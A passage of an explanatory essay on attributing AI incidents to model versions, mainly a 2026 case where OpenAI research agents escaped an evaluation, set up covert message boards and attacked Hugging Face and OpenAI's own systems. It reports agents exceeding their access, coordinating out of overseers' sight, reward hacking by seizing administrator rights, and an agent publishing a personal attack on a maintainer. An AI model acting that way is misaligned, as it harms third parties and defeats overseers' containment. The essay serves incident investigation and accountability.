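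Other inquiries followed, but less is public about the records they seek. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley, who opened a Senate investigation, criticised OpenAI for redacting many important details from its report. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about the security and risks of its models. According to Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026), Delaware, which had approved the company's restructuring a year earlier, also served a subpoena.

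In the letters and the subpoena published in August and early September, only the House members asked for the model versions, and their request has no legal force. Alabama could enforce its demand, but it would have to work out the versions from whatever documents it receives.

### The dispute over "rogue" agents

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that this interest in the models is a mistake. A model cannot be blamed, they say, because it has no intent or knowledge of its own, and its outputs result from people's decisions about its goals and safeguards. They see the attack as a conventional failure of safeguards, for which a company can be held responsible in the usual way. They warn that investigators who start from the model's behaviour "risk building the company's defense for it", because the company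 can then present the incident as new and unforeseeable.

The paper's main evidence is a table with a 64-day timeline compiled from OpenAI's disclosures. The last column gives an assessment of how much an investigator would gain from knowing the version at each point.

| Date | What OpenAI did | What the version would add |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, and shut nothing down | Whether HPIM gave the first warning |
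| 27 June | Traced a network scan to an evaluation and let it continue | Whether the same model was involved again |
| 5–7 July | Found that someone had taken over Artifactory, made partial repairs and resumed the evaluation | Whether it knowingly restarted the model responsible |
| 23–25 July | Shut down the research models, then stopped training and inference | Whether it had stopped the right ones |
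| 29 July | Found another checkpoint still running | Which weights it had missed |

Much of the timeline supports Nguyen and colleagues. By 7 July, OpenAI knew that its package store was not a secure barrier. Restarting agents behind it was a risky decision whichever model they ran on, because they had been trained to find security flaws. An investigator can also ask, without reading inference logs, who made the decision, what they knew and what OpenAI would have lost by pausing.

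But how serious some of these decisions were depends on which model version was involved. If HPIM caused the trouble in May and June, OpenAI restarted a model that it had twice seen break its limits. If other models caused it, the warnings were about the environment, and the case against the company would rest more on poor containment. The count of 64 days runs from 26 May to the discovery of the last checkpoint on 29 July. It would be 58 days if it ended when OpenAI shut down the research models on 23 July. Whether the longer figure is fair depends on what that last checkpoint was and what it had been doing.

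The version can also determine whose decisions to examine. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 went out of scope far more often than Sol, even though the classifiers were off for both. If outputs result from human decisions, as Nguyen and colleagues maintain, part of this difference may come from how Anthropic and OpenAI trained their models. An investigator who looked only at AISI's management would miss the developers' possible role.

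Naming the version can make it seem that the problem disappeared with the model. OpenAI says that it never intended to release HPIM and has deactivated it. Both statements may be true and still leave that impression, although the staff who let the evaluation continue had been relying on the same monitoring and package store for every model they tested.

Nguyen and colleagues are less convincing when they say that the public language of the inquiries often slips into talk of rogue agents. Blumenthal does talk this way in his letter, but he also asks when OpenAI's safety committee learned of the breaches and why the company released Astra so soon afterwards. Alabama never uses the word "rogue" in its subpoena. It asks for safety measures, employees' complaints about model testing and the names of those who made them. These questions concern management, and the answers will be easier to assess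 alongside a list of the versions involved.

### Open models without a known operator

In all these cases, somebody knew who had run the agents. In February 2026, an agent built with OpenClaw submitted a change to Matplotlib, a widely used open-source library for drawing charts. When a maintainer rejected it, the agent researched him and published a personal attack under its own persona. AI Investigations classifies the case as "attribution blocked" because nobody has reliably identified the operator. People also dispute how far the agent acted without human direction.

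Identifying the model would help investigators find an unknown operator only if a company was serving it. The company could search its records for the agent's calls and find the account that paid for them. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so its developer has no account to look up. Investigators then have to trace the operator through other things the operator needed, such as a server, an account on the site where the agent posted, or a stolen credential.

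The developer may then be the only party anyone can name, so people may be inclined to blame it. Holding it responsible could be reasonable in some cases, for example if it released the weights knowing that the model readily attacked people and had done nothing about it. But the operator may have trained the model further to remove its safeguards. A lineage test can connect the altered version with the original, but can't identify who altered it. Blaming the original developer for a version that behaves differently would misidentify both the weights that produced the actions and the party responsible for them.

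In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) summarise their memo responding to New York's law. They want incident reporting to cover the whole chain of companies involved in deployment, because developers of open-weight models often can't see what happens to their models. They would also judge risk by an agent's autonomy, tools and setting instead of the computing power used in training. They cite work from the University of Toronto showing that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If such a worm ran its model on the machines it infected, tracing an attack to the computer it came from would only lead investigators to another victim.

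Their proposal would help when a hosting company or toolmaker notices something the developer can't. Several parties would file partial reports, which someone could match by time, address or account. It wouldn't make an operator who is hiding come forward, and it could burden small companies that only supply a component. Matias and Zhang believe New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, so they recommend making reports cheaper to file and setting strong conflict-of-interest standards.

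New York's law also seems to leave a gap when someone alters a model. The law defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, the required computing power to train a model. A company that adds a little training to another company's open-weight model would probably not qualify, even though its version produced the action. The original developer has to report only once it learns of the incident, and could argue that the altered version isn't its model.

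Members of the public can file reports too, but New York's office is only required to review those from developers. The Matplotlib maintainer's report would not have qualified, because the agent attacked his reputation but injured nobody.

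## What is not learned when attribution fails?

To prevent another incident, someone has to decide which model or setting to change, and a wrong attribution can lead them to change the wrong one. If the contractor's log incorrectly listed `small-1`, the contractor would have a reason to keep `small-2`, which deleted the online shop's customer table in 12 of 20 replays.

### Headlines about GPT-5.6 Sol

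When OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face, it named GPT-5.6 Sol but described the other model only as "pre-release", so journalists had only one model name to put in a headline. In Italy, the headline of Punto Informatico's *Hugging Face* blamed the cyberattack on GPT-5.6 Sol. Calibre800's *GPT-5.6 SOL HACKEO POR SI SOLA A HUGGINGFACE; OPENAI* (2026) says Sol hacked Hugging Face "by itself". That phrase probably meant without human direction, but the headline mentions no other model.

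Sometimes the mistake appeared only in the text that search engines and social networks display. *OpenAI’s AI Models Broke Free and Hacked Hugging Face* (Mitchell, 2026) mentions both models, but the page's description blames Sol alone. The visible headline of 24 Канал's *OpenAI зізналася, що саме вона винна у зламі Hugging Face* (2026) blames OpenAI, while the title in the page's code blames "GPT-5.6 Sol" models.

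Other outlets were more careful. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) describes both models, and Moon's (2026) headline, *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own*, names only the developer. METR later found that about 95% of the attacking agents ran on HPIM, the unreleased model, so Moon's less specific headline was more accurate. These few examples can't show how common the mistake was.

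The difference matters to readers who want to protect themselves, because customers could stop using Sol but had never been able to use HPIM. A reader who takes the attack for a product defect may miss that it was mainly a warning about how AI companies contain the models they are testing.

Coverage of the August reports corrected the roles of the two models but could introduce a subtler error. OpenAI had written that the Sol agents in the attack, unlike the commercial GPT-5.6, "were configured to run in evaluations" and had reduced safeguards. Covering OpenAI's report, the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn wrote that the Sol "version" involved was not the one on sale. It then explained the special configuration, but a reader who remembers only the first sentence would think that the commercial product has different weights, which OpenAI didn't say.

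According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), paying ChatGPT users received an updated GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 August, while ChatGPT Work and the coding agent Codex kept the earlier version. OpenAI distinguishes the two by month of release, July and August. A complaint from September that mentions only "GPT-5.6 Sol" could be about either version. A tester who tried to reproduce a Codex agent's misbehaviour in ChatGPT would be testing the wrong weights, and might report that the problem had gone away.

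### Repairs in the wrong place

In early July, OpenAI repaired one component while the fault in another remained. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent use a message board and reach the internet. The leaders who responded to the trouble in Artifactory on 5 July did not know about the board, and treated the trouble as a weakness in a package store. Staff blocked a route to administrator rights, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the store. By 8 July, HPIM agents had set up a new message board. The rebuild had also erased the old board, including messages that might have helped identify the runs involved.

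Once OpenAI knew which model had led the attack, it could examine the training behind it. It found that agents had probed their surroundings increasingly often during one of the training runs that contributed to HPIM. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp but had no tool to do it. The agent took administrator rights on its machine, changed the time and earned a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. In one such run, unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant overall, but its more serious forms increased sharply. An investigator who believed the early headlines would have looked for these patterns in Sol's training instead.

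Withdrawing the right model may also not be enough. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether HPIM would eventually have influenced commercial models indirectly, for example by generating training data for them. If a withdrawn model has already generated training data for another, the second model may have picked up the first one's behavior. An investigator can check for this only if the developer records which model produced which training data.

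People can also mistake a configuration fault for a trait of the model. OpenAI didn't name the model it used to test the effect of its production software, so neither Sol's customers nor people deciding whether HPIM would be safe under better conditions can tell how far the hundredfold reduction in attacks applies to their case.

### Incidents that nobody can link

OpenAI told Reuters that its agents' activity on the German wiki was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that attack. The two incidents may well have come from different runs, but the same model could still have been involved in both. Willison dates the wiki posts to between 24 May and 2 July 2026, with about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. In May and June, OpenAI began training several research models, including HPIM. Researchers told METR that the models in the Hugging Face attack had tended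 to improvise message boards since at least May.

The public evidence doesn't show whether one model version was behind both incidents or separate models were. If it was one version, restricting access to it might remove most of the danger, but if separate models were responsible, OpenAI would need to look for a cause in their shared training. The same question arises for the twelve other websites that Fortune reported in September, where the agents were only "seemingly built by OpenAI".

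Incident databases are supposed to help people make such connections. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that groups news articles about AI incidents and adds AI-generated summaries. In early September 2026, it had at least three entries about the wiki. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* dated the start of the events to May 2023. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* placed them in spring 2024. *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* gave no year and treated the events on the wiki and the attack on Hugging Face as one incident.

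| | "Evade Detection" | "Covert Coordination" | "Unauthorized Takeover" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the events | From May 2023 | Spring 2024 | No year |
| Hugging Face attack | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Included |
| Who was affected | General public | General public | Business |
| Task of the AI system | Content generation, reasoning and planning | Content generation, goal-driven organisation | Goal-driven organisation |
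| Model or version | No field | No field | No field |

The summaries may give the wrong year because some news reports gave only months. The Next Web, for example, wrote that the activity ran from May through June, and a model summarising such an article may add a year based on its training data. The OECD states that the monitor's information does not represent its official views, and the OECD may have corrected or merged the entries since.

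The wrong year is especially harmful in an entry with no version field, because the date is then the best clue to the version. In May 2023, OpenAI's most capable public model was GPT-4. A researcher who trusted that entry would look for the cause in models three years out of date, and would have no reason to connect the wiki with an attack in July 2026. The entry that combined the two incidents creates the opposite problem by presenting a connection that OpenAI denies and nobody has established.

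OpenAI hasn't published the version, so the entry could not have named it, but a version field could have recorded it as unknown, as Transluce's volunteers do in some of their reports. Someone could then search for all unresolved incidents when new evidence appeared. Separate fields for the developer, operator, version and configuration would also let an entry record that OpenAI had confirmed the first two without implying anything about the others.

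### Counts without rates

Incident databases collect bad runs. People who rely on them usually don't know how many other runs there were, so they can't calculate a failure rate. If a database lists one event three times, even its count of failures is unreliable.

For the Hugging Face attack, the counts are unusually good (1,074 HPIM runs and 122 Sol runs on the message board), but METR doesn't divide the tens of thousands of launched agents between the models. Two invented divisions show how much depends on this:

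| Runs launched | HPIM runs on the board | Sol runs on the board |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 of each model | 10.7% | 1.2% |
| 20,000 HPIM, 2,000 Sol | 5.4% | 6.1% |

In the first case, HPIM is about nine times as likely as Sol to end up on the board. In the second, Sol is slightly more likely, although the counts are the same.

Even with the right totals, the comparison would be unfair if the two models had different tasks or settings. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. OpenAI found that these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents with larger allowances for reasoning were also more likely to join. If HPIM had received more of the unsolved tasks or larger allowances, its rate would have been higher even if the two models had the same tendencies. To correct for this, an investigator needs the task and configuration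 of every run, including the thousands in which nothing happened, which a company has the least reason to keep.

### What later investigators need

METR proposed a standard for such investigations on 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. The investigators would establish which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards. They would then examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the company's planned fixes would address the cause.

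METR got only part of this access at OpenAI.

| Access METR proposed | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | It could run Sol but not HPIM |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and a copy of the main message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
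| Retraining without parts of the data, to test their influence | Outside the agreed scope |

The first row matters most for attribution. Without HPIM, METR could read transcripts of what its agents had done but couldn't test whether they would do it again with a different prompt, a solvable task or no message board. An investigator with the weights could run these tests by changing one condition at a time.

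The weights are of limited use without the environment. To repeat the July runs, an investigator would also need the scaffold, the prompts, the reasoning limits, the tasks and the package store with its flaws intact. Responders have good reasons to destroy some of this. On 20 July, OpenAI disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. It also reinstalled machines it knew the agents had compromised, a step that erases anything not copied first.

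On 20 July, OpenAI saved a copy of the message board, which METR relied on to trace messages to runs. By then, agents had already gained administrator access to the system holding the board. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered the record in any important way, but can't rule it out.

### Locking a dangerous model away

OpenAI moved the whole family of HPIM checkpoints to restricted storage, removed copies from their original locations and began to encrypt them with new keys. It did so because the model's agents had found previously unknown security flaws and broken out of an environment that the company had tested and validated. Anyone who stole the weights could also run the model without OpenAI's restrictions.

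Unlike deleting the weights, these measures preserve the evidence. But a company can preserve a model without letting anyone run it. The attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August asked it to keep its materials, and a company can fully comply with such a request without anyone testing anything. An investigator who thinks of a new explanation next year will need both the keys and permission to use them.

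Some tests are much less risky than repeating the original runs. In a single-turn replay like Anthropic's, the model proposes an action but no software executes it. OpenAI could run such replays on a machine with no network connection and let outsiders choose the transcripts. The outsiders would never hold the weights, and staff could check the outputs for dangerous code before releasing them. These replays would show whether HPIM tends to join an attack under given conditions, but not how hundreds of its agents would influence one another. Testing that would require live agents and a much stronger sandbox, and it may be reasonable to wait until such a sandbox exists.

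METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed thirty of them in the public version and removed some context on how HPIM had been trained and used. Outsiders would need that kind of information to work out whether HPIM was connected with other incidents, such as the wiki incident.

### Who sets the terms of an investigation

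Critics of the METR investigation object that OpenAI chose what the investigators could examine. The agreed period ended on 13 July, before agents took control of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The agreed questions left out three that METR had proposed: whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI had added a question about whether the test itself had contributed. Some critics conclude that the result should not be called independent, because METR depends on OpenAI's goodwill for future access.

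METR had defended the arrangement in its report, writing that it "sets an excellent precedent for independent third-party investigation". OpenAI did not have to invite anyone, and it let the investigators return twice for better data. METR also made sure in advance that it could describe the scope and terms of its work, which is why critics know so much about the restrictions. METR adds that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes a removal.

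However, METR acknowledges that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its substantive claims. The admission supports the critics' view of the incentives but doesn't show that any particular finding is wrong. This pressure seems fairly unlikely to have affected the finding that HPIM made up about 95% of the attackers, since METR had traced messages to individual runs. The omitted questions are a greater loss, because METR could not have answered them within the agreed scope, however careful it was.

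Some critics would prefer something more like an air accident investigation, in which a public agency decides what to examine and what to publish. With a legal right of access, investigators would not have to worry about being invited back. They would also need the expertise to run a dangerous model safely, and a law would have to define which incidents are serious enough to investigate. Until such a law exists, voluntary access is often the only kind available. METR suggests quick, narrow inquiries followed by full ones lasting weeks or months. This would make better use of voluntary access if the company keeps the weights, environments and uneventful runs until the second stage.
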